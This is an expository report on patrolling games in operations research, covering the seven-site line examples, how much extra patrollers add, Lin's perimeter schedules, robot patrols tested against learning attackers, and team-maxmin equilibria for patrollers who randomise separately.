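# Patrolling games with several patrollers and coordinated attackers

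## The patrolling game with one patroller and one attacker

A patrolling game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender who moves among places that need protection and an attacker who chooses where and when to strike. A museum has more rooms than guards and a border has more crossing points than vehicles, so some places are always unguarded, and an attacker needs only enough undisturbed time at one of them. The aim is to find which routes the defender should take, and how randomly she should choose among them, to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. The theory developed in operations research, and computer scientists and roboticists have since extended it to patrols by machines.

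*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of patrols to the 1970s, when researchers used known crime rates to work out how to spread police over a city or a highway. These rates are a reasonable guide to ordinary crime but a poor guide to a thief or terrorist who studies the patrol and plans around it, which is the reason to treat the problem as a game. The basic game has one patroller and one attacker, and most models with teams on either side start from it.

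### The rules

Alpern, Morton and Papadaki set out the model in *Patrolling games on graphs* (2010) and published it in 2011 as *Patrolling games*. The places to protect are the nodes of a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. This report calls them sites, but they are also known as nodes, targets or segments. Time is divided into periods. In each period the patroller stays where she is or moves along a link to a neighbouring site. The attacker picks a site and a starting period, and needs *m* consecutive periods there, where *m* is the attack duration, also known as penetration time. If the patroller is at his site in any of those *m* periods, she intercepts the attack and the payoff is 1. Otherwise the attack succeeds and the payoff is 0.

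The game has two forms. The one-off form lasts *T* periods. In the periodic form, time is a circle of *T* periods, such as the hours of a day, and the patroller repeats a closed route. With *T* = 24 and *m* = 5, for example, an attack can run through midnight.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions: an attack always comes, every site is worth the same, and every link takes one period to cross. Attacks are rare, but Alpern, Morton and Papadaki defend the first assumption by arguing that patrolling has no point unless one assumes an attack will happen, and that their game can be part of a larger one in which the attacker may choose not to attack.

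If a fixed route leaves any site unvisited for *m* periods in a row, the attacker can strike there during the gap without being intercepted. Both players therefore do better with a mixed strategy, which picks a route or an attack at random with chosen probabilities. The payoff is then the probability of interception. The game is zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, a number *V* such that the patroller can guarantee an interception probability of at least *V* and the attacker can hold it to at most *V*. A pair of strategies that achieves this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

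With *n* sites, *V* is at least 1/*n* and at most *m*/*n*. The patroller can guarantee 1/*n* by picking a site at random and staying there. The attacker can hold her to *m*/*n* by fixing his timing and picking a site at random, since she visits at most *m* sites during the attack. If the sites form a ring, she achieves *m*/*n* by starting at a random site and walking around the ring.

Other layouts have much more complicated solutions. For six sites in a line, with *T* = 5 and *m* = 3, Alpern, Morton and Papadaki found a value of 3/8 in the one-off game. To hold the patroller to this value, the attacker must randomise over time as well as place, and attack the two central sites only in the middle of the game. If he spreads his attacks evenly over the possible starting times, she can get 13/30. The periodic version of this game has a value of 4/11.

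### Seven sites in a line

Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki (2018), in *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks*, solved the periodic game on a line for attacks that take two periods (*m* = 2). In one of their examples, seven sites stand in a row, numbered 1 to 7, with links between neighbours, and the patrol repeats every 12 periods.

The patroller can win with probability at least 1/4, whatever the attacker does. She chooses one of the four links (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (6,7), each with probability 1/4, and moves back and forth along it for the whole game. She is then at each end of the link in every second period, so she catches any two-period attack at either end. Site 6 is an end of two of these links, so an attack there fails with probability 1/2. Every other site is an end of exactly one, so an attack there fails with probability 1/4.

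The attacker can fix two consecutive periods and attack site 1, 3, 5 or 7, each with probability 1/4. In those two periods the patroller can visit only one site or two neighbouring ones. No two of the four sites are neighbours, so she can visit at most one of them and wins with probability at most 1/4. Since she can also guarantee winning with probability at least 1/4, the value of the game is 1/4.

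Some natural alternatives do worse. If the attacker spreads his attacks over all seven sites, a patroller who keeps moving catches 2/7 of them, which is more than 1/4. If the patroller walks from one end to the other and back, which takes 12 periods, she catches an attack on site 1 for only 2 of the 12 possible starting times, or 1/6. A game often has more than one optimal patrol, though, and the tour can be part of one. Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki show that she also guarantees 1/4 if she makes the full tour with probability 3/4 and otherwise shuttles on (1,2) or (6,7), with probability 1/8 each.

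Whether the period is even also matters. When *T* = 3, a shuttling patroller must pause somewhere to return to her starting point by the end of the period, and the value drops to 5/21, or about 0.238. For odd periods of five or more, the value is again 1/4, but she needs a more complicated mixture of lopsided shuttles.

For *m* = 2 and an even period, the same reasoning solves the game on any graph. The patroller assigns weights to the links, making their total as small as possible while the weights at every site add up to at least 1. The patroller then picks one link, with probability proportional to its weight, and shuttles along it. The value is 1 divided by the total weight. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the weights quickly.

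### What the attacker knows

In the game above, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Much of the security literature instead uses a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker then chooses his best response. The outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The reason for this model is that patrols repeat daily, and an attacker who watches long enough learns their probabilities.

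This change alone costs the patroller nothing in a zero-sum game. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, recall the standard result that in finite zero-sum games for two players the Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide. In the seven-site example she could publish her four probabilities and still catch a quarter of the attacks. The order of moves starts to matter when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, and Korzhyk and colleagues give a small illustration:

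| | Second player plays c | Second player plays d |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| First player plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff. If both players choose at the same time, *a* is always better than *b* for the first player, so the second player chooses *c* and each gets 1. If the first player can commit to an even mixture of *a* and *b*, then *d* is as good as *c* for the second player. If the second player breaks this tie in the first player's favor, the first player gets 2.5.

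An attacker who knows the patroller's strategy may or may not also see where she is. On the seven-site line, an attacker who sees her shuttling between sites 1 and 2 is certain to succeed by attacking site 7, so a strategy that is optimal against an attacker who can't see her can fail every time against one who can. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) calls these cases "no visibility" and "full visibility"; in both, the attacker knows the strategy in advance. Mellor and colleagues study the first case, with an adversary who may know the patrol policy but never the patroller's current location.

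Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012), in *Patrolling security games*, built the standard model in which the attacker knows the patrol strategy, watches every move from outside and can wait as long as he likes before attacking. Sites may differ in value and in how long an attack takes. The patroller's strategy gives the probabilities of her next move after each history of sites visited. The attacker's options take the form "enter site *t* once the patroller has just followed history *h*". The probability of capture for each option is the chance that the patroller's random walk, starting from the end of *h*, reaches *t* before the attack ends. She chooses her move probabilities to make the worst of these cases as good as possible for her. Basilico and colleagues show that, for a fixed length of memory, committing to a strategy never leaves her worse off than playing without commitment.

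*The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) measures how much an attacker gains from seeing the patroller only when she is at his site. She works from a base, from which she can reach any of *n* sites in one period. The attacker waits at his site for her to leave and then chooses how long to delay. With *m* = 2, he does best to attack in the second period of her absence. In the first period she is certain to be at the base, one step away, but in the second she may well be at another site, too far away to return in time. She counters by sometimes staying at the base for an extra period, about half the time when there are many sites. The value of the game is (2*n* − 1) − 2√(*n*(*n* − 1)). For seven sites that is 0.039, compared with 1/7, or 0.143, when the attacker sees nothing. As *n* grows, the factor by which seeing her reduces the value approaches four.

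### How hard the problem is

The seven-site line is an easy case because every attack takes the same time, the layout is simple and the attacker cannot see the patroller. When attack durations differ, it is very hard even to decide whether a perfect patrol exists. Suppose each site has a deadline, the longest it may go without a visit, and each pair of sites has a travel time. The problem is to decide whether one patroller can meet every deadline forever. If she can, she stops every attack, even by an attacker who can always see her.

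Basilico and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for NP-complete problems. To show that solutions can be checked quickly, they relied on a bound on the length of the shortest repeating route. Ho and Ouaknine (2014), in *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete*, refuted the bound with a small example in which it allows at most 10 steps but the shortest repeating route takes 11. They also gave a family of examples whose shortest repeating route grows exponentially with the largest deadline, so that even writing the route down takes too long for a quick check.

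Ho and Ouaknine's main result puts the problem in a harder class, the PSPACE-complete problems. These are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Ho and Ouaknine translate a known PSPACE-complete problem about logical formulas into a map of sites. The patroller can cross each part of the map in one of two directions, which stand for "true" and "false", and the deadlines force her choices in one round to agree with those in the next. The problem remains hard even if a nearly perfect patrol is enough. Kůr, Musil and Řehák (2025) note in *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* that it is NP-hard to decide whether some strategy keeps the expected damage below a small threshold.

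These results concern the worst case, and many actual instances are manageable. Basilico and colleagues' program for fixed routes handled maps of about 500 sites in around ten seconds, with a success rate of at least 90%. For random patrols, they mostly restricted the patroller to rules that depend only on her current site, and they found optimal such rules on maps of up to 75 nodes, 15 of them worth attacking.

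That restriction can increase the expected damage. Kůr and colleagues illustrate this with a line of three locations, A, X and B, where A and B are worth protecting, each attack takes 4 time units and each step takes 1. At X, a patroller without memory can only choose between A and B at random, with fixed probabilities. The attacker waits until she sets off towards B and then attacks A, and he succeeds if she chooses B again the next time she reaches X. Her best strategy is to choose each end with probability 1/2, which gives an expected damage of 1/2. If she can remember which end she has just left, she can walk from end to end and return to each within 4 time units, which reduces the damage to 0. This requires two memory states at X and one at each of the other locations.

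Until recently, people chose how much memory each location needs by guesswork or expert judgement. Kůr and colleagues automate this choice. Their program starts without memory and improves the probabilities by gradient descent, changing them in small steps that lower the damage. When progress stops, it takes the attacks that are close to the worst one and computes which change of probabilities at each location would reduce the damage from each attack. In the three-location example, countering the attack on A requires more visits to A and countering the attack on B requires fewer, so the two corrections cancel. Because of this conflict, the program gives X a second memory state and optimises again.

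Tests of the method covered more than 50 maps, with 200 runs of up to three minutes for each setting. On a two-floor office building, four memory states at every location are enough in principle for a perfect patrol. No run with the same amount of memory everywhere found one in time, but the automatic assignment did. On a large airport map, it did worse than a hand-designed assignment. The method is a heuristic with no guarantee of reaching the optimum, and the hardness results rule out such a guarantee for any fast general method.

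### What changes with teams

With more than one patroller, it matters how the team members make their random choices. Under joint randomisation, a single random draw fixes what every member does, so the team plays what are called correlated strategies. The team then acts as a single player and, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains, can secure the full value of the corresponding two-player zero-sum game. Under separate randomisation, each member makes an independent draw. The members may agree on the probabilities beforehand, but none of them knows the results of the others' draws. The best result that a team with one shared goal can guarantee this way is the team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). In some games, it gives the team far less than joint randomisation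 does.

A game with several attackers needs a definition of their shared goal. They may want to maximize the total damage from all successful attacks. They may need at least one success, as when a single bomb on board is enough. Or they may need every attack to succeed, as when a network fails only if all of its backups fail. *Additive Security Games* (2022) notes that sums have been studied far more than other payoffs. *Non-additive Security Games* (Wang, Liu and Shroff, 2016) lets the payoff depend on which combination of sites the attacker hits, which covers the second and third goals.

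The two choices interact, as a simple example shows. Two patrollers protect four sites, and each can guard one site for the length of an attack. The first guards site 1 or site 3, the second guards site 2 or site 4, and each site is guarded half the time. Under joint randomisation, one coin toss decides whether the patrollers guard sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4. Under separate randomisation, each patroller tosses her own coin. Two attackers strike at the same time.

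| Result for the attackers | Joint draw, strike at 1 and 2 | Joint draw, strike at 1 and 4 | Separate draws, either strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Chance that both succeed | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The first row never changes, because a sum depends only on site coverage, the overall probability that each site has a guard. The other two rows depend on which sites have guards at the same time. Against this joint draw, attackers who need one success would choose sites 1 and 4, and attackers who need both attacks to succeed would choose sites 1 and 2. The patrollers' best joint draw therefore depends on the attackers' aim, even when the coverage of every site is fixed.

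## Several patrollers sharing a line or a perimeter

A larger team protects every site better, but each extra patroller may add less than the one before. In the simplest case, *k* patrollers face a single attacker, who makes one attack and fails if any patroller reaches his site in time. Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki (2018), in *Optimizing Periodic Patrols against Short Attacks on the Line and Other Networks*, worked out when *k* patrollers are exactly *k* times as likely as one to stop the attack, with optimal play on both sides. Their paper is the refereed version of the preprint that solved the seven-site line.

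### The most a team can add

If *V* is the value of the game with one patroller and *V*(*k*) is the value with *k*, then *V*(*k*) is at most *kV*, because a lone patroller can copy the team. She draws the *k* routes as the team would, picks one at random and walks it. Whenever the team would have stopped the attack, at least one of the routes reaches the site in time, and she has picked such a route with probability at least 1/*k*. She therefore stops any attack with probability at least *V*(*k*)/*k*, which can't exceed *V*, the most a lone patroller can guarantee. The argument doesn't depend on the layout or the attack duration, so it holds for any patrolling game of this kind.

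A team falls short of *kV* if its members walk routes that would be poor choices for a lone patroller, or if two members stop the same attack, since stopping it twice is worth no more than stopping it once. Alpern and colleagues give the matching condition for equality: each member plays a strategy that is optimal for one patroller, and no two members ever intercept the same attack. (Overlap does no harm at a site that the plan guards more heavily than it needs to.)

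The seven-site line with two-period attacks and a period of 12 meets this condition. One patroller can guarantee a 1/4 chance of stopping an attack there. The line divides into four posts: the links (1,2), (3,4) and (5,6), on which a patroller shuttles, and site 7, where she stands still. A patroller stops every attack on her own post and no others, so *k* patrollers who take *k* of the four posts at random stop an attack with probability *k*/4, and four patrollers stop every attack.

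Alpern and colleagues prove that *V*(*k*) = *kV* on a line of *n* sites whenever *k* is at most *n*/2, for odd periods as well as even ones. Odd periods take more care, because a shuttling patroller has to pause. With a period of 3, she spends two periods at the end where she pauses and stops every attack there, but she visits the other end only once and stops two attacks out of three. On seven sites, three patrollers achieve three times the lone patroller's 5/21 by choosing at random among four arrangements:

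| Site left out | Links patrolled |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2,3), (4,5), (6,7) |
| 3 | (1,2), (4,5), (6,7) |
| 5 | (1,2), (3,4), (6,7) |
| 7 | (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) |

Each patroller takes one link and pauses at its odd-numbered end with probability 6/7. An even-numbered site always has a patroller on its link, so the team stops an attack there with probability 1/7 + (6/7)(2/3) = 5/7. An odd-numbered site has a patroller on its link in three of the four arrangements, so the probability there is (3/4)(6/7 + (1/7)(2/3)), which is also 5/7, or three times 5/21. The plan needs joint randomisation because all three patrollers must follow the same draw of the arrangement.

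### Four patrollers on seven sites

When the period is even, the value on a line with *k* patrollers is *kV* until it reaches 1. This does not always hold for odd periods. Alpern and colleagues give a counterexample with the same seven sites, period 3 and four patrollers, where the value is 19/21, below the bound of 4 × 5/21 = 20/21.

On a line of seven sites, the attacker can limit four patrollers to a 19/21 chance of stopping the attack by choosing evenly among all 21 possible attacks, one for each site and starting period. A patroller who must return to her starting point after three periods can visit at most two sites. She stops at most five attacks, three at the site where she pauses and two at the other. Four patrollers therefore stop at most 20, counting repeats. To reach 20, each must visit two sites, and since there are only seven sites, two patrollers must share one. Each of them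 stops at least two of the three attacks there, so both stop at least one of the same attacks, and the team stops at most 19 different attacks.

The patrollers can always reach 19. In one of their plans, they occupy these sites and then return to where they were in period 1:

| Period | Patroller 1 | Patroller 2 | Patroller 3 | Patroller 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
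| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Sites 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 each have a patroller in two of the three periods, so every attack there fails. Sites 1 and 3 have a patroller only in period 3, so an attack on either succeeds if it runs through periods 1 and 2 and fails otherwise.

Alpern and colleagues list seven such plans, which leave open sites 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 7, 5 and 7, 5 and 6, and 4 and 6. Each site appears in exactly two of these pairs. Starting each plan one or two periods later gives 21 plans in all, and each of the 21 attacks succeeds against exactly two of them. If the team picks one of the 21 plans at random, it stops any attack with probability 19/21.

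In the preprint, Alpern and colleagues had put this value at 6/7, or 18/21. They reasoned that each patroller can make only one site completely safe, so four patrollers can make at most four sites safe. This overlooks patrollers who take turns at a site, as patrollers 3 and 4 do at site 6 in the plan above.

| Number of patrollers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, period 12 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
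| Value, period 3 | 5/21 | 10/21 | 15/21 | 19/21 | 1 |

With a period of 3, each of the first three patrollers adds 5/21 to the probability of stopping an attack, the fourth adds 4/21, and a fifth is needed to stop every attack. All of these results are for attacks that last two time periods. Alpern and colleagues expected that analysing longer attacks would require further ideas.

### A perimeter under observation

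The attacker in the line game cannot see the patrollers, but in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2020) he can watch them pass. Patrollers leave a base on a closed perimeter, walk around it once and return. The defender chooses when each one leaves, in which direction and at what speed, but the long-run average must be λ departures per unit of time. An attack takes time *t* at any point, and each patroller who passes during it detects it with probability *p*. The attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy. He picks a point and a window of time, watches for as long as the window allows and chooses when to attack.

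If all patrollers walk in the same direction at the same constant speed, the gaps between them are the same at every point on the perimeter. It then makes no difference where the attacker strikes, and only the timing of the patrollers' departures matters.

The defender's limit comes from the number of patrollers who pass during an attack. On average this cannot exceed λ*t* for every possible attack, because the attacker is free to choose any time. If *N* patrollers pass, the detection probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and each further patroller raises it by less than the one before. For a given average, the defender therefore wants *N* to vary as little as possible. If λ*t* is 3.2, the best she can hope for is that three patrollers pass with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2. Writing *w* for the whole part of λ*t* and *r* for the remainder, Lin shows that the value of the game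 is

*V* = 1 − *r*(1 − *p*)^(*w*+1) − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)^*w*.

Against an attacker who can't see the patrollers, the defender reaches this value by sending them out at equal intervals, starting at a random time. An attacker who can see them attacks just after one passes, so he always meets *w* patrollers and never *w* + 1. The defender could instead send patrollers out according to a Poisson process, in which a departure is equally likely at every moment regardless of past departures. Watching then doesn't help the attacker, but *N* varies a lot, and some attacks meet no patroller.

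Lin's schedule uses equally spaced slots and randomizes only some of them. For λ*t* = 3.2, the slots are a quarter of an attack duration apart. Of every four consecutive slots, three always get a patroller and one gets a patroller with probability 0.2, drawn independently each time. Any attack, whenever it starts, spans four consecutive slots, so it always meets three patrollers and meets a fourth with probability 0.2. The attacker may learn the pattern of slots by watching, but nothing he has seen helps him predict whether the next uncertain slot will be filled, so no starting time is better for him than any other.

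Putting numbers into Lin's model shows how much the choice of schedule can matter:

| Departure schedule | Detection probability, λ*t* = 3.2, *p* = 1/2 | Detection probability, λ*t* = 0.8, *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lin's schedule, attacker watching or not | 0.888 | 0.80 |
| Equal intervals, attacker not watching | 0.888 | 0.80 |
| Equal intervals, attacker watching | 0.875 | 0 |
| Poisson process | 0.798 | 0.55 |

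When there are plenty of patrollers, an attacker who watches them gains little by it, even if they move at equal intervals. When the gap between patrollers is longer than an attack takes, he always succeeds against equal intervals but fails four times in five against Lin's schedule.

In the uniformed patroller game, by contrast, the patroller's chance of success could fall almost to a quarter if the attacker could see her. That game has one patroller, so the attacker can infer from her absence how far away she may be. Lin's defender can send the next patroller at any time, so the attacker may learn nothing from a sighting about when the next one will come.

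This depends on the limit being a long-run average. If the defender has a fixed number of patrollers for the day, the attacker can count them. Lin gives the example of 40 patrollers for a 12-hour day, a ten-minute attack and an attacker who can wait for up to an hour. The day has 72 ten-minute slots, and a random 40 of them get a patroller, so each slot has one with probability 40/72, or 0.556. At best, the attacker sees a patroller in each of five slots before he strikes, which leaves 35 patrollers for 67 slots and lowers the probability for the next slot to 0.522. The advantage is small because his window is short compared with the day.

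Lin also assumes that *p* and *t* are the same all around the perimeter. Where they differ a little, he suggests planning for the shortest attack and having patrollers slow down where attacks are harder to see. He leaves open what happens if the attacker has an accomplice who watches or disrupts the patrols elsewhere. His patrollers do not turn back partway, unlike the fence-patrolling robots discussed in a later section, which turn at random.

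### Scattered and unequal sites

Many real sites differ from one another and do not lie in a line. In *Robust patrol strategies against attacks at dispersed heterogeneous locations*, McGrath and Lin (2017) study a team of patrollers who need time to travel between such sites. The sites differ in how long an inspection takes, how long an attack takes and how much an undetected attack costs. The team tries to minimize the expected cost against an attacker who picks the site that suits him best. The article builds on McGrath's (2013) dissertation, *Optimal Patrol to Detect Attacks at Dispersed Heterogeneous Locations*, which gives the method in full.

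With several patrollers, the time since a site was last inspected can take any value, so the game has infinitely many states and can be solved exactly only in a few special cases. McGrath instead looks for a good mixture of two kinds of simple plans. In a partition plan, each patroller independently patrols her own group of sites. In a shared-tour plan, all *k* patrollers follow the shortest tour through every site, evenly spaced, so the time between visits to each site is 1/*k* of the tour time.

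There are too many partitions to try them all, with more than 2.4 quadrillion for 25 sites and five patrollers. McGrath's program starts from *k* sites that are far apart and adds each remaining site to the nearest group. It then calculates the expected cost in each group and moves sites so that the group with the highest expected cost loses one and the group with the lowest gains one. It repeats this until no new partitions appear. The program then treats the choice of plan as a zero-sum game, with a row for each site, a column for each plan and the expected cost of an attack in each cell. Linear programming gives the probabilities with which the team should pick each plan.

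McGrath tested this on 1,000 random problems of each size. As the true optimum is unknown, he compared the results with a lower bound on the cost that any team could achieve:

| Sites and patrollers | Cost above the bound, initial partitions | Cost above the bound, after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, 2 patrollers | 4.83% | 2.82% |
| 15 sites, 3 patrollers | 6.97% | 3.32% |
| 20 sites, 4 patrollers | 9.57% | 4.16% |
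| 25 sites, 5 patrollers | 11.40% | 4.64% |

Rebalancing matters more as the team grows. Shared tours add little when patrollers can go directly between any two sites. With ten such sites, leaving these tours out raises the gap only from 2.82% to 2.99%. Shared tours matter more when the sites form a ring, because a patroller with a group of neighbouring sites wastes time going back and forth between the ends of the group. With 15 sites in a ring, the best mixture included the shared tour in 82.7% of problems.

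Results were worst when travel took twice as long and attacks 1.5 times as long as in the main tests. With 25 sites and five patrollers, the cost was 18.11% above the bound. Part of this gap may come from the bound. McGrath could compute the optimum for a single patroller on small problems, and there too the bound was loosest with these travel and attack times. The plans are also limited, because patrollers either split the sites or space themselves out on one route. McGrath names closer cooperation as a subject for further work. One compromise is to have all patrollers cover the most important area together and give each a separate part of the rest. *Approximation Algorithms for Cooperative Multi-Robot Patrolling in Core-Periphery Graph Settings*, by Bassot, Carpin and Basilico, studies robot teams on maps with a high-priority core and a lower-priority periphery.

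Mellor and colleagues model a single patroller who chooses how long to search on each visit to a site and may fail to find an attacker who is there. The model doesn't show how a team should divide the sites, but its results apply to a team member with a group of sites of her own. An attack does damage until she finds it, so she tries to minimise the expected time to discovery at the site where that time is longest. If travel took no time, she would do best to split her effort continuously among the sites, giving each a share inversely proportional to the rate at which she finds attackers there.

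When travel between sites takes time, the best route depends on their layout. Mellor and colleagues compare a simple cycle, which visits each site once per round, with a sweep, which searches the sites on the way out and again on the way back. For three equally spaced sites in a line, with neighbours one time unit apart and a detection rate of 1, the best sweep takes 5.657 time units to find an attacker and the best simple cycle takes 5.932. If all three sites are one unit from each other, the simple cycle is faster, at 5.333 against 5.657. In an example with two pairs of sites far apart, the best simple cycle takes 21.366 time units, and visiting both sites of a pair twice before crossing to the other pair reduces this to 16.527.

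### Robot teams against attackers who learn

The models so far assume an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, gave simulated attackers limited time to learn about a robot team by watching it. They tested four patrol methods in which robots decide for themselves where to go next. DTAP robots allocate sites by auction, CBLS robots learn as they patrol, using Bayesian statistics, and ER robots use a simple formula based on how long each site has probably gone without a visit. Each RAND robot picks a neighbouring site at random, avoiding any that another robot has announced as its target.

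The researchers simulated each method on three maps with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, and recorded 50 one-hour patrols for every combination. They then tested the recordings against five attackers, each of whom had 5, 20 or 60 minutes to complete one attack lasting 30, 90 or 180 seconds. One attacker struck at a random time and place. Another waited until he saw a robot leave a site, then struck that site immediately. A third knew the future course of the patrol and served as a theoretical limit. The other two were learning programs, one from earlier work and one new.

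The new program trains a small neural network from scratch in every trial. It records how near the robots are to each site, how fast they are approaching and how long ago the last visit was. One attack duration after each observation, it can check whether an attack begun at the time of the observation would have succeeded, and it trains the network on the result. It waits until at least half its time has passed, then attacks when the network predicts success and waiting longer would risk finding no other opportunity. A trial without an attack counts as a failure.

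The new program succeeded in 60% of trials when it had 5 minutes and in 76% when it had an hour. The random attacker stayed at about 53%. The patrol methods had different weaknesses, as the attackers' average success rates show:

| Patrol method | Random attacker | Attacker who strikes as a robot leaves | New learning attacker | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
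| ER | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| CBLS | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| RAND | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

RAND did worst against the learning attackers, although nobody can predict its moves. Its robots sometimes leave large areas empty for a long time, and an attacker only has to notice such an area. DTAP did best against most attackers but worst against the one who strikes as a robot leaves. Robots under some of the other methods often turn straight back to a site they have just left, but DTAP's don't, so an attacker who sees one leave knows it won't come straight back. Equal intervals on Lin's perimeter have the same weakness.

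Ward and colleagues conclude that patrols against intelligent attackers need efficient coverage, even if that makes them somewhat more predictable. The optimal plans on the line and on the perimeter also randomize, but only among patrols that already cover the sites well, so the failure of RAND is not evidence against mixed strategies in general. None of the four methods in the study randomizes this way, and three of them aim only to keep the time between visits short.

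The study also found that extra robots helped less as the team grew. A single robot defeated the new learning attacker in 9% of trials, two robots in 17%, four in 30%, eight in 45% and twelve in 56%, so twelve robots succeeded about six times as often as one. Overlap between robots probably accounts for part of the shortfall from a twelvefold increase, but the patrols were not optimal, so the figures cannot be used to test the bound *V*(*k*) ≤ *kV*.

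Ward and colleagues tested the attackers on recordings of three real robots that patrolled an office with the RAND method. With 20 minutes to watch and act, the new program succeeded in 92% of 30-second attacks, 84% of 90-second attacks and 68% of 180-second attacks. The random attacker succeeded in 80%, 72% and 56%, respectively. Ward and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from these differences because there were only 25 recordings. The attacker that strikes as a robot leaves succeeded in every 30-second attack but in only 24% of 180-second attacks.

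## Patrollers who cannot coordinate their random choices

Three patrollers on the seven-site line can do three times as well as one, but only if they all follow the same random draw. An office that writes everyone's schedule can arrange this easily, but many places have no such office. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues cite the port of New York, where the US Coast Guard and several police departments each schedule their own boats. They consider it unrealistic to expect such independent organisations to pool their patrols. Patrollers without a private channel must also randomise separately.

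### The team-maxmin equilibrium

Von Stengel and Koller modelled this situation as a game between a team and one adversary. All members of the team receive the same payoff, and the adversary wants it to be as low as possible. The members may talk before the game but not during it. Once they have fixed their probabilities, some attack is the worst one for them, and the team looks for the probabilities that make this worst case as good as possible. In symbols, the team-maxmin value is

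max over *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ of min over *y* of *u*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*),

where *x*ᵢ is the mixed strategy of patroller *i*, *y* is the attacker's choice and *u* is the team's expected payoff.

Von Stengel and Koller proved that every solution of this problem is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no other Nash equilibrium gives the team more. The second result holds because the attacker plays a best response in any Nash equilibrium. The team therefore gets the worst-case payoff for its probabilities, and the team-maxmin value is the highest worst-case payoff it can achieve with any probabilities.

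The first fact is harder to prove, because it requires an attacker's strategy that gives no patroller a reason to change hers. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extends the result to games with infinitely many strategies, using an argument that also explains the finite case. The argument starts from the team's best probabilities and uses a second game, in which the team's payoff is the sum, over all patrollers, of what the team would get if that patroller alone changed her strategy. This is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, so it has a value and an optimal strategy for the attacker.

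Suppose the team could do better in the imaginary game by moving away from its chosen probabilities. Then in the real game all the patrollers could take a tiny step in that direction together. The effect of this joint step is nearly the sum of the effects of the individual steps, because the interactions between them are of the order of the step size squared. The step would therefore improve the team's worst case, which is impossible because that worst case was already the best possible. So the team cannot gain by moving in the imaginary game, and the attacker's optimal strategy there completes the equilibrium in the real game.

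### Two patrollers and three sites

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how patrols become less effective when patrollers make their random choices separately. An attacker strikes one of three equally valuable sites, A, B and C, and each of two patrollers can guard one site for the length of the attack.

If the patrollers use the same random draw to choose which site to leave empty, they guard each site with probability 2/3. They can't do better, because an attacker who picks a site at random finds it empty with probability at least 1/3.

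If they draw separately, suppose that patroller 1 divides her time between A and B, and patroller 2 between C and B. Each goes to her own end site with probability *p* and to B with probability 1 − *p*. The coverage of A and C is then *p*. Site B is empty only when both patrollers are at the ends, so its coverage is 1 − *p*². Raising *p* helps the ends and hurts the middle, and the lowest coverage is highest when the two are equal:

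*p* = 1 − *p*², so *p* = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

Each patroller should therefore go to her end site with probability 0.618 and to B with probability 0.382. The attacker then fails with probability 0.618 wherever he strikes.

In Jiang and colleagues' version, each patroller can reach only the two sites she uses in this plan, but letting both go anywhere doesn't help. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the probabilities that patrollers 1 and 2 are away from site *i*. Each patroller is away from two of the three sites, so the *a*'s add up to 2, and so do the *b*'s. An attack on site *i* succeeds with probability *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. If the team keeps all three products at or below some number *c*, then each *b*ᵢ is at most *c*/*a*ᵢ and at most 1. The sum of these limits is largest when the *a*'s are *c*, 1 − *c* and 1, and it then equals 1 + *c*/(1 − *c*) + *c*. This reaches the required 2 only if *c*² − 3*c* + 1 ≤ 0,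 so *c* is at least (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The coverage of the weakest site therefore never exceeds about 0.618.

If each patroller instead picks one of the three sites with equal probability, any given site is empty with probability (2/3)² = 4/9 and guarded with probability 5/9.

| Plan | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Chance that both choose the same site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
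| Joint draw | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Best separate draws | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.146 |
| Separate draws, all sites equally likely | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| One always at A, one always at C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

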